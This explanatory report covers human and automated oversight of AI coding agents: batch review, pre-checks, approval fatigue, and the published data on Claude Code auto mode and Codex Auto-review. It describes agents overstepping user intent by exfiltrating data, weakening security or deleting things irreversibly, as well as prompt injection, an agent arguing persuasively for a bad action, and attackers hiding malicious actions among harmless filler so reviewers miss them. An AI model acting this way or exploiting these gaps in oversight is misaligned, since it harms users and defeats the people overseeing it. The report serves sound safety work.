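# Batch review and automated pre-checks in human oversight of AI actions

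## What a human review costs and how grouping and pre-checks change the sum

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools. It can run commands, edit files, query databases and call other software. Most agents now in use are built around a large language model, which produces text in reply to text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as working in a loop. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and returns the results. A developer can also place a checkpoint in the harness that holds an action until a person approves it.

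Much of the human oversight of agents depends on checkpoints where a person approves proposed actions, and agents now propose more actions than people can read carefully. People who have to approve a long run of routine actions stop reading them closely, which engineers call approval fatigue. Two common remedies are batch review, in which one human decision or one sitting covers several related changes, and pre-checks, which are automated tests of a proposed action that run before a person has to judge it. Whether either remedy helps depends on how many items reach the person, how long each takes to review, what share of the harmful ones the person stops, and how often the check is wrong.

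### Where a person can step in

The earliest point for human review is before each single action. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI developer Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code long asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. This gives the user a chance to prevent harm but little information to judge by, because a command can hide its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports that the study analysed. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt was too opaque for an informed answer.

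A person can also review a plan before the agent starts on it. In the workflow described in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), the agent checks a plan for ambiguity just before carrying it out and asks the user to settle any important unresolved choice before it starts the work that depends on it. If execution takes at least ten tool calls or five minutes (both thresholds are adjustable), the agent also checks its results before reporting them.

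A person can also review the finished change. Programmers have long reviewed each other's work this way, as a proposed set of code changes that GitHub calls a pull request and Meta calls a diff. Staging extends the idea beyond code by holding an agent's changes apart from the real files or systems until someone accepts them. The reviewer sees the effects of the agent's actions, not just the intentions shown in a command prompt, and makes one decision instead of perhaps fifty.

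The last kind of review happens after the agent has acted, using a log or trace of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of such review with an agent that operates a computer. With the usual verbose trace, participants missed small errors that mattered. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. A more serious limit is that reviewing afterward cannot undo a payment or an email.

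Most products mix these points according to risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical scheme with three tiers. The agent performs routine, reversible actions and logs them. It announces medium-risk actions and gives the user a short time to cancel, such as 30 seconds. It waits for approval before doing anything costly or irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a different mix in Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Escalation means passing an action to a person because the automated checks did not settle it.

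### What each pre-check can expose

Six kinds of pre-check recur in these systems, and each exposes a different sort of fault.

- A test runs the software on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it finds wrong behaviour in the cases that somebody thought to write down.
- A type checker reads code without running it and finds values of the wrong kind, such as text where a function needs a number.
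- A policy engine compares an action with policy-as-code (rules on permitted actions in a form that a program can evaluate) and finds exact violations, such as a write outside an allowed folder.
- A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems an action can reach; it contains damage, and its record of attempted access reveals overreach.
- A dry run shows what an action would change without changing it, which brings out side effects that nobody intended, such as the deletion of a database during a routine update.
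- A model-based reviewer is a language model that judges the action against written instructions, and it can find faults of context, such as a harmless-looking command that goes beyond what the user asked for.

All six can miss problems. Jarmak (2026) describes several of these gaps in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. A passing test suite covers only the tested behaviour under the tested conditions, tests that an agent generates can repeat the code's mistaken assumptions, and a sandbox limits effects without establishing intent. Jarmak recommends using the simplest mechanism that can settle each problem, with fixed rules for exact violations and a model only where the case needs interpretation. Jarmak concedes that this ordering rests on one practitioner's account, and nobody has measured it independently. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*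 adds a security reason to prefer fixed rules, warning that hostile text in a request can cause a language model to rate the request as low-risk. It therefore recommends that fixed logic make the final decision on risk, with a model's opinion as an optional addition.

Pre-checks can also shorten the reading itself if the reviewer gets their results with the change. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that run computer networks, proposes that the person should review a bundle and never a chat transcript. The bundle holds the proposed change, its preconditions, the completed checks, a plan for a gradual rollout, conditions for reversing it, and pointers to the evidence. This makes careful review easier, which matters because clicking "approve" takes no effort. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong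 AI answers when checking took less effort or an error had higher stakes; asking reviewers to be more careful changes neither the effort nor the stakes.

### Clearing checks and blocking checks

The same test can be used as a clearing check or a blocking check, depending on what happens to the actions that pass. A clearing check lets actions it finds safe go ahead without human review, so the person sees only the rest. With a blocking check, the person sees only the actions that pass, because those it finds faulty are stopped or sent back to the agent.

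Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A clearing check passes 90% of the 990 safe actions and 1 of the harmful ones. A blocking check stops 8 of the harmful actions and, to keep the example simple, none of the safe ones.

| Arrangement | Actions left to read | Harmful among them | Harmful share | Harmful actions that run unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 0 |
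| Clearing check | 108 | 9 | 8.3% | 1 |
| Blocking check | 992 | 2 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Blocking check, then clearing check | about 101 | 1.8 on average | 1.8% | 0.2 on average |

The clearing check removes nearly nine-tenths of the reading but almost none of the harm. The blocking check removes four-fifths of the harm, but the person still has to review 992 actions. No blocking check could lower that number much, because only ten actions were harmful. It does save repeat reviews, because a change that fails its tests goes back to the agent for repair without a person having to find the fault, write it up and read the corrected version.

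The catch rate is the share of harmful or faulty items that a reviewer or check stops. The false-negative rate is the share of such items that a check lets through, here 10% for the clearing check and 20% for the blocking check. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a check stops. In a clearing check, this rate almost entirely determines the person's workload, since 99 of the 108 actions left to read are safe ones that the check did not clear. Halving the rate from 10% to 5% would leave about 59 actions to read. Jarmak points out that even a 1% false-positive rate means 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions.

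Real gates often combine the two uses, as in the last row of the table. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual order, in which deny rules come first and have absolute priority, allow rules then approve low-risk actions, and a person reviews whatever neither set covers.

Users can also create clearing rules while they work by telling an agent not to ask again about a certain kind of command. AWS considers these standing approvals useful for routine work, but cautions that the user then exercises judgement only once, when granting the approval. It recommends tying each approval to a specific command, type of parameter or resource, and advises against unlimited approvals for a whole class of operations. Nobody has estimated the false-negative rate of such broad approvals when they serve as clearing checks.

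### When a clearing check beats reading everything

Let m be the share of harmful actions that a clearing check wrongly clears, and h the person's catch rate on what remains. The harmful actions that someone stops are those that the check holds back and the person then catches:

share caught = (1 − m) × h

If h is 50% and m is 10%, the check and the person together stop 45% of the harmful actions. The person alone would have stopped 50% by reading all 1,000 actions with the same attention. If attention stays the same, a clearing check always lowers the share stopped, because it can only take harmful actions away from the reader.

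The case for clearing is that attention does not stay the same. Write h₀ for the catch rate of a person who reads everything and h₁ for the catch rate of the same person on the shorter pile. The clearing check wins when (1 − m) × h₁ is greater than h₀, which is to say when

h₁ / h₀ > 1 / (1 − m)

With m at 10%, the catch rate has to rise by a factor of about 1.11, for example from 50% to just over 55.6%. With m at 50%, it has to double. Even a perfect reader of the shorter pile catches no more than 1 − m of all the harm. Someone who already catches 95% while reading everything therefore can't improve safety by using a check that clears 10% of the harm, though they may save a great deal of time.

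The argument depends on how badly people do when they read everything, because the worse they do, the less a pre-check has to raise their catch rate. The website Hyrax reports that people approving commands one by one in an Anthropic experiment had a catch rate of 13.6%. From that starting point, a check with m at 10% needs to raise the rate only to 15.1%. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This suggests that the catch rate is low in everyday use too, but doesn't prove it, since most of those prompts presumably deserved approval.

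*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how workload affects a reviewer's attention. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a fixed capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further item, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 and harmful actions spread evenly, a reviewer of all 1,000 actions in the illustrative stream would catch about 24% of the harmful ones. A reviewer of only the 108 actions left after the clearing check would catch about 53% of the harmful ones in that pile. Counting the harmful action that the check wrongly cleared as a miss, that is 48% of the total, about twice the share caught without the check.

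Turan's simulation used 125 actions of a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to classify. At a review capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the check escalated everything, and 42% got through at the best setting, which escalated 64% of the actions. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless filler. The attacker had a 40% chance of approval with 50 filler actions when the policy escalated 88% of routine actions. When the policy escalated 26%, the chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 filler actions.

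None of this is evidence about people. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, as the paper makes clear, and the existence of a best setting below full escalation follows from that assumption. The labels also reflect one author's judgement. Three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk reached only moderate agreement on the same actions, so m depends on whose definition of "harmful" is used. The model does show that more escalation can reduce safety if attention falls fast enough.

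In practice, m is the hard number to obtain because nobody reviews the actions the check has cleared. Jarmak recommends regularly sampling the unflagged cases, with more weight on those where the check is likely to fail. Plain random samples often miss harm when it is rare. In the illustrative stream, a random sample of 100 of the 892 cleared actions would include the one harmful action only about 11% of the time.

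### What slips past a blocking check and a person

For a blocking check, let m again be the share of harmful actions that the check lets through. The residue is what gets past both the check and the person:

share missed = m × (1 − h)

If the pre-check misses 20% of harmful actions (m) and the reviewer catches 50% of those (h), 10% get past both, or one of the ten harmful actions. That looks rather good for two mediocre filters. The formula is exact if h is the reviewer's catch rate on actions that got past the check, but hardly anyone has that number. The available figure is usually a catch rate for faults in general, and the faults that get past a check are not a representative sample of those.

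Suppose the two harmful actions that pass the check are subtle, and people catch such actions 10% of the time. The residue is then 18%, although the person may still catch 50% of harmful actions overall. More generally, if r is the correlation between a miss by the check and a miss by the person, the residue grows by r × √(m(1 − m) × h(1 − h)). In this example, a correlation of 0.3 raises the residue from 10% to 16%.

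Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how correlated errors compound when several checks follow one another. In Han's example, half of the candidate answers start out wrong, each check passes 30% of the wrong ones on average, and the correlation between checks is 0.3. Multiplying the miss rates as if the checks were independent gives an error rate of 8.3% among the answers that pass two checks. The true rate is 13.3%, 1.6 times as high. After five checks, the independent estimate is 0.24% and the true rate is 4.7%, about twenty times as high. The gap grows because each check removes the errors that are easiest to catch and leaves the harder ones for later checks. If some errors pass every check of a given family, adding more checks from that family cannot bring the error rate to zero.

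Han's numbers come from theory and synthetic data, and the theory treats the checks as interchangeable, though a test suite and a human reviewer are not. The direction of the result still applies to them, but the multiples may differ. There are also ordinary reasons to expect a person and an automated check to miss the same faults. Some faults are hard for either to catch. A programmer who misunderstood a requirement may have written both the tests and the notes that the reviewer reads. A reviewer may also relax after seeing that all the tests passed. Jarmak notes that a passing result can speed up approval even when the risk lies outside what the tests covered.

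The overlap in errors between model-based reviewers has been partly measured. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors are correlated, more so when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites one public leaderboard on which two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Most of these questions were multiple-choice, which is quite different from judging a shell command. Still, an agent and a reviewer built on the same model are a poor substitute for two independent readers, and Han recommends varying the source of evidence (another model family, a tool, an outside record) before adding another round of review from the same source.

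Overlap has a milder effect on clearing checks. If a check wrongly clears one of ten harmful actions, and the person would have missed that action anyway, no additional harmful action gets through, because the person still catches five of the remaining nine. When the check and the person tend to miss the same actions, a blocking arrangement therefore looks safer than it is, while a clearing check lets through fewer additional harmful actions than m alone suggests.

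### The cost of a batch

Grouping works on the time per item. A reviewer has to load the context before judging anything: what the task was, which part of the system it touches, why the change exists. Call that set-up time s, and call the time to judge each item v. If n items share one context, then

time per item = s/n + v

If s is 4 minutes and v is 1 minute, again for illustration, a single item takes 5 minutes to review. Each item takes 1.5 minutes in a batch of 8 and 1.1 minutes in a batch of 40. Going from 1 item to 8 therefore saves 3.5 minutes per item, while going from 8 to 40 saves only another 0.4 and lengthens the sitting from 12 minutes to 44.

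An observational study supports the split between set-up and judgement. In *Code Review as Decision-Making*, Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025) listened to ten developers at a software company think aloud through 34 code reviews. The reviews took between 1 and 75 minutes, with an average of 19. Developers first picked a review and worked out its context and rationale, then moved on to a loop of understanding, assessing and deciding. After an interruption, they started again from the beginning in a third of cases, so an interrupted review can mean repeating the set-up, s.

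The same study suggests that grouping may save less time than the illustration implies. Orientation made up 27% of the coded passages of speech and analysis 73%. If speech roughly tracks time, s is about 5 minutes of a 19-minute review and v about 14, and a batch of 8 reduces the time per item only to about 14.5 minutes. The saving can never exceed s/(s + v), which is 80% in the illustration and 27% here. Grouping saves the largest share of time when the items are tiny and the context is large, so it suits a run of file edits in one task better than a set of substantial pull requests.

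The formula is also accurate only if the items share a context and v stays at one minute through the fortieth item. Experiments are needed to test whether reviewers' attention holds up over a long batch.

Grouping has another drawback when the reviewer must accept or reject a whole batch, because good items are rejected along with faulty ones. If each item independently has a 2% chance of a fault, the chance that a batch of n items contains at least one fault is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 15% for a batch of 8 and 55% for a batch of 40. A reviewer who rejects every batch with a fault would reject more than half of the batches of 40, and each rejected batch would contain, on average, between one and two faulty items and more than 38 good ones.

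A rejected batch has to be reviewed again. In a pessimistic case, the reviewer finds every fault and rereads the whole batch each time, and every new version has the same 2% risk of a fault per item. The review time per accepted item is then the time to review one item once, divided by the chance that a batch has no faults.

| Batch size | Minutes per item, one reading | Chance of at least one fault | Minutes per accepted item, all-or-nothing |
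|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2% | 5.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 15% | 1.8 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 22% | 1.7 |
| 40 | 1.1 | 55% | 2.5 |

Under these assumptions, the cost per accepted item is lowest with batches of 12, and is higher with batches of 40 than with batches of 8. Letting the reviewer accept some items and return others removes most of the extra cost of large batches. If the tool does not allow this, the reviewer has a strong incentive to let a small fault through to avoid returning the 39 good changes in the same batch, which also lowers h.

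Faults can share a cause, as when an agent misreads one instruction and applies the mistake to every file it touches. In the extreme case, 2% of batches are entirely faulty and the rest are clean. The average number of faults is the same as before, but only 2% of the batches of 40 now need rejecting, and rejecting them discards no good work. Review also takes less time, because a few items can represent the whole batch. The risk is that the whole batch now depends on one judgement. A reviewer with a 50% chance of catching each of 40 independent faults would almost certainly notice at least one. But a reviewer who fails to recognise a repeated mistake in the first file will probably miss it in the others too, so the chance of noticing it at all stays close to 50%, and a miss lets all 40 faults through.

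## Asking a person to approve each command: Claude Code's permission prompts

With permission prompts, a person reviews commands one at a time. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode, where a language model judges risky actions instead of the user. Users can still choose the older arrangement, now called Manual mode. Anthropic has published usage figures and a large experiment on Manual mode, which offer a rare chance to compare what approval is supposed to do with what people do.

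### What the prompt shows

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code reproduces a typical prompt, which shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can approve the command, approve it and turn off further prompts for commands that begin with `npm test`, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. If the user adds a comment to a refusal, the agent receives it as the reason and continues working. A refusal without a comment normally stops the agent's turn, so to keep the agent working, the user has to approve the command or comment on the refusal.

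Claude Code normally runs many of the safest commands without a prompt, using a built-in list of commands that only read, such as `ls` and `grep`.

When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same code repository. The position of the wildcard determines which commands the rule allows. `Bash(git log *)` allows only commands that display a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` allows every command of the version-control program git, including those that discard work. The rules match a command's text, regardless of its effect. For example, the documentation warns that a rule for `devbox run`, which runs other commands in a prepared environment, also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the contents of the current folder.

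### How people answer

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they accepted 97%. Neither post explains the rise. Newer models may propose better commands, users who often refuse commands may have moved to other modes, or people may be reading the prompts less.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users review the prompts carefully. If 1 prompt in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.5% of prompts, and someone who approved every prompt without reading it would approve 100%. Users approve 97%, so they refuse more prompts than the perfect reviewer would, but some of those refusals were surely of harmless commands that the user just didn't want.

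For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 107 others about permissions. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could pick several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they pay more attention when the risk is higher, as with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee complained that having to approve everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

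Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem to review its commands more carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action and found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts.

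Volunteers in both surveys reported their own behaviour, and they probably overstated their diligence, in which case the true figures are worse.

### Rules that make the prompts stop

Many users avoid the decision by writing rules that allow some shell commands in advance. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by hand by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% with rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any Python program and so is nearly as broad. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. Almost everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent more or less free use of the shell in the first case, and about half did in the second.

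Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either turned off all prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

A broad allow rule is a clearing check that examines almost nothing. `Bash(python:*)` clears both a script that formats a table and a script that uploads the user's passwords, because both commands start with `python`. Users who add the rule after approving fifty harmless scripts may not be expressing a considered preference. Salerno and colleagues advise designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since they may only reflect fatigue. Few users seem to compensate by checking afterwards. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions.

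### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans differ from commands in nearly every respect, not only size, so these figures are not enough to show that people review larger units better, which would be a strong argument for batch review.

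A plan describes an approach in ordinary language, so most developers can form an opinion of it. A prompt to approve a command usually gives them much less to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which surveys approval systems, finds that most prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, the least informative form. Abstract plans and previews of file changes are the most informative, but products use them for plan approvals and file edits, and seldom for commands.

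Plans may also deserve rejection more often than commands do. The developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues stepped in mainly because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Developers can spot the first two of these problems in a plan, before the agent has done any work on it. Rejecting a plan is therefore less disruptive than refusing a command halfway through a task, and may only mean asking for a revision.

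People who reject many plans can also miss dangerous ones. Someone who sends back four plans in ten over matters of design could still approve one whose sixth step wipes a database. To isolate the effect of size, an experimenter would have to show people the same commands, with the same planted danger, either one at a time or as a group. The plan figures do show that Claude Code's users are willing to say no when they have something they can judge. There is weaker evidence of this in the survey, where developers who inspected diffs were less likely to wave through four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. The survey cannot show whether reading diffs made them more careful.

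### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Measuring the catch rate directly requires planting dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. Auto mode was then tested on the same commands.

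The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other two cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
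| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers rarely caught the dangerous commands that auto mode missed. They caught 6 of the 116 it allowed, about 5%, compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked, about 15%. If the two sets of misses had been unrelated, testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. The correlation between the misses is modest, about 0.09, but it means testers were more likely to miss a command if auto mode had missed it too. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

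The table also shows how much the outcome depends on who makes the final decision. Suppose auto mode had merely escalated its 937 suspicious commands to the testers, and the testers had reviewed them no more carefully than before. They would have stopped 137, or 13% of the total, which is slightly worse than having no automatic reviewer. People would presumably look harder at a rare prompt that came with a warning, but the experiment did not test this.

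Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest published sign of approval fatigue among users of coding agents. But fatigue explains few of the misses. If every tester had kept to the early rate, the group would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and would still have approved about 874. Most testers missed the danger before the study had much chance to tire them, though they may already have had the habit of clicking "yes".

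Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, either. Each tester saw one planted command, so the comparison is between different people at different points in a session. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose those points at random. If it did not, testers who clicked quickly could have reached their fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones, and the late group would have looked careless even without fatigue.

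With only one command per tester, the 13.6% catch rate is also ambiguous. It could mean that everyone notices about one danger in seven, or that about one person in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none. If the second is closer to the truth, choosing the right reviewer would help more than shortening the queue.

The 13.6% is best treated as a rough figure. Anthropic commissioned the study of its own product, chose what to publish and had a commercial interest in a favourable result for auto mode. The testers had no codebase of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful, though knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The published comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would score 100% on it, so the 89% means little without a false-positive rate.

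The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas dangerous commands in real use are often harder to recognise. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests do not lead to safe behaviour, but points to the 11% that auto mode missed. He also describes a harder case: a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some "model files" before running the tests, and the download tool steals data. The command would look like ordinary preparation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this attack, and a hurried person would hardly do better.

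People can do much better under other conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The 34 participants who had to approve every action saw 18 plain-language prompts, each stating the data, recipient or amount involved. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants blocked 59.6% of those and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, spending about eight seconds per prompt.

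That is over four times the catch rate in Anthropic's study, but the two studies measure different skills. More than a third of Yan's actions were out of bounds, so participants had good reason to stay alert, and the session ended before fatigue could set in. Some of the overreach was also mild. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Even so, Yan's result makes it hard to blame Anthropic's 13.6% on a general inability to supervise an agent. The frequency of prompts, their wording and the rarity of real danger all seem likely to matter, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

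### The fatigue curve, assumed and measured

Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer dates from June 2026, two months before Anthropic published its experiment. A guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets through those below a threshold and escalates the rest to a person. The person's reliability depends on ℓ, the number of actions escalated so far, and on a capacity C:

R(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

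This is the curve described earlier; with a capacity of 25, reliability falls to half at the fiftieth action. A dangerous action can get through if the guard clears it without showing it to the reviewer, or if a tired reviewer approves it. A lower threshold reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second, so the best threshold lies between the extremes. Turan searched for the best threshold at three capacities.

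| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best rates look high because Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 test actions as needing either approval or an outright block. Even escalating 64%, or 80 actions, would not cover them all. Nearly every command in an ordinary session is routine, so two-thirds would be too high a rate to aim for there. Because the fatigue curve is an assumption, Turan proposes a study to fit it to real reviewers as the next step.

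Anthropic's two data points are not such a fit, but they allow a first comparison. The measured catch rate fell, as Turan assumed it would, to less than a third of its early value. Turan's simulated reviewer starts at 100% and never drops below 20%, whereas Anthropic's testers started below that minimum, at about 17%. Turan concedes that assuming a perfect fresh reviewer is optimistic, and that the simulation therefore understates how much danger gets through.

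At the measured catch rates, a shorter queue would stop much less harm than Turan's curve predicts. Take the earlier stream of 1,000 actions with 10 harmful ones, and suppose that a person catches 17% of the harmful actions among the first 50 they read and 5% after that. If they read everything, they would catch between 5% and 6% of the harmful actions. If a clearing check first cut the queue to 108 actions, wrongly clearing one harmful action in ten, they would catch between 9% and 10%. Turan's curve with a capacity of 25 gave 24% and 48% for the same two cases. The proportional gain is similar, but at the measured rates about nine-tenths of the harmful actions still get through, and even a person who read everything without tiring would catch only 17%.

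*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates fatigue in sessions of ten tasks, where each prompt makes the person more likely to approve the next one. It compares several policies on when to ask, and their ranking changes with the assumed strength of the fatigue. The paper concludes only that fewer prompts help if the remaining ones are those that matter.

Yan's study is a small test of whether people pay more attention when the queue is shorter. In a second group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and left 10 for the participants, including all 7 that went beyond the task. Any gain in attention should therefore have raised the share of those 7 that participants blocked. They blocked 53.9%, slightly less than the 59.6% in the group that reviewed all 18 actions, though with 44 and 34 people in the groups, the difference may be chance.

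A third group of 35 people set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and saw 10.9 prompts on average. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action, mostly because they said yes to prompts more often. The comparison is imperfect because Yan assigned the later recruits only to this group. Eighteen prompts are also too few to cause the kind of fatigue that Anthropic measured after 50, so the study doesn't show whether fewer prompts would help in a long coding session. It does show that people don't necessarily pay more attention when they see fewer prompts.

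## Sandboxes and automatic reviewers that decide before a person is asked: Codex and Claude Code

Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can each send permission requests to a second language model instead of the user. Actions the model approves run without anyone seeing them, and those it refuses go back to the agent. The model is therefore both a clearing check and a blocking check. The user sees only the few cases where the agent finds no safer route. Safety depends mostly on the share of unsafe actions the model catches and on whatever limits a sandbox adds.

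### Codex: from 720 questions to 3

By default, Codex runs commands inside a sandbox that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that a command can read most files on the machine, can write only in the project folder, and has no network access. A few sensitive parts of the folder, such as Codex's own settings, stay read-only. The agent can edit source code without asking, but it has to request an exception to download a package or write outside the project folder. Before April 2026, a person had to answer each request that no standing rule covered.

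With Auto-review, which OpenAI released that month, the request goes to a second Codex agent. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, describes this as a change of reviewer that grants no new permissions. The reviewer gets the exact request and a short transcript, and can run read-only checks if it needs more context. Its instructions are to refuse actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security or destroying data irreversibly. After a refusal, the first agent must find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end that agent's turn.

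Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the result with a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Agent proposed | 10,000 |
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewing agent | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied | 7 |
| Agent continued by a safer route after a denial | 4 |
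| Agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. The sandbox lets most actions run without a decision, and the reviewer reduces the number of remaining requests that reach a person by a factor of 240 (OpenAI's general figure is about 200). These ratios depend on the work and on the sandbox's settings.

Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure a catch rate, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user wanted by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. It also denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, or hostile instructions planted in text that the agent reads. That figure covers three kinds of attack and drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included,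 though OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious enough to block.

The snapshot and the catch rate give a rough estimate of how many harmful requests the reviewer approved. If all 7 denials were correct and the reviewer caught 90.3% of harmful requests, about 7.8 of the 720 requests were harmful and it approved fewer than one of them. If some denials were mistakes, the estimate is lower. But if real overeager actions are harder to recognise than synthetic ones and the reviewer catches only half, it could have approved 7 harmful requests while denying 7. Neither estimate covers harm done by the 9,280 actions that the reviewer never saw.

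The approval rate is also hard to interpret as a measure of accuracy. OpenAI found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had already approved. Each of the other 0.9% was either a false alarm or a dangerous action that a user had let through, and OpenAI does not report how many were of each kind.

### Claude Code: three tiers and a two-stage classifier

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first contains actions that cannot change anything, such as reading files and searching text, and actions that the user's narrow rules allow. Anthropic suspends broad rules such as `Bash(python:*)` while auto mode is on, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands from review. The second tier contains edits to files inside the project, which run without review because the user can inspect and undo them through version control. The third tier contains everything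 else, including web requests, changes outside the project and any shell command that the first tier has not cleared. A model that Anthropic calls the classifier reviews these actions.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is instructed to err towards blocking and gives a one-word answer without reasoning. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. Only flagged actions go to the slower second stage, which is told to reason carefully about the same input and gives the final answer.

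In the design Anthropic published in March 2026, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the outputs of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent could argue persuasively for a bad action, for instance by claiming the user had implicitly approved it. It removes the outputs because they can include files and web pages that contain prompt injections. A separate probe scans the outputs and warns the agent about suspicious text.

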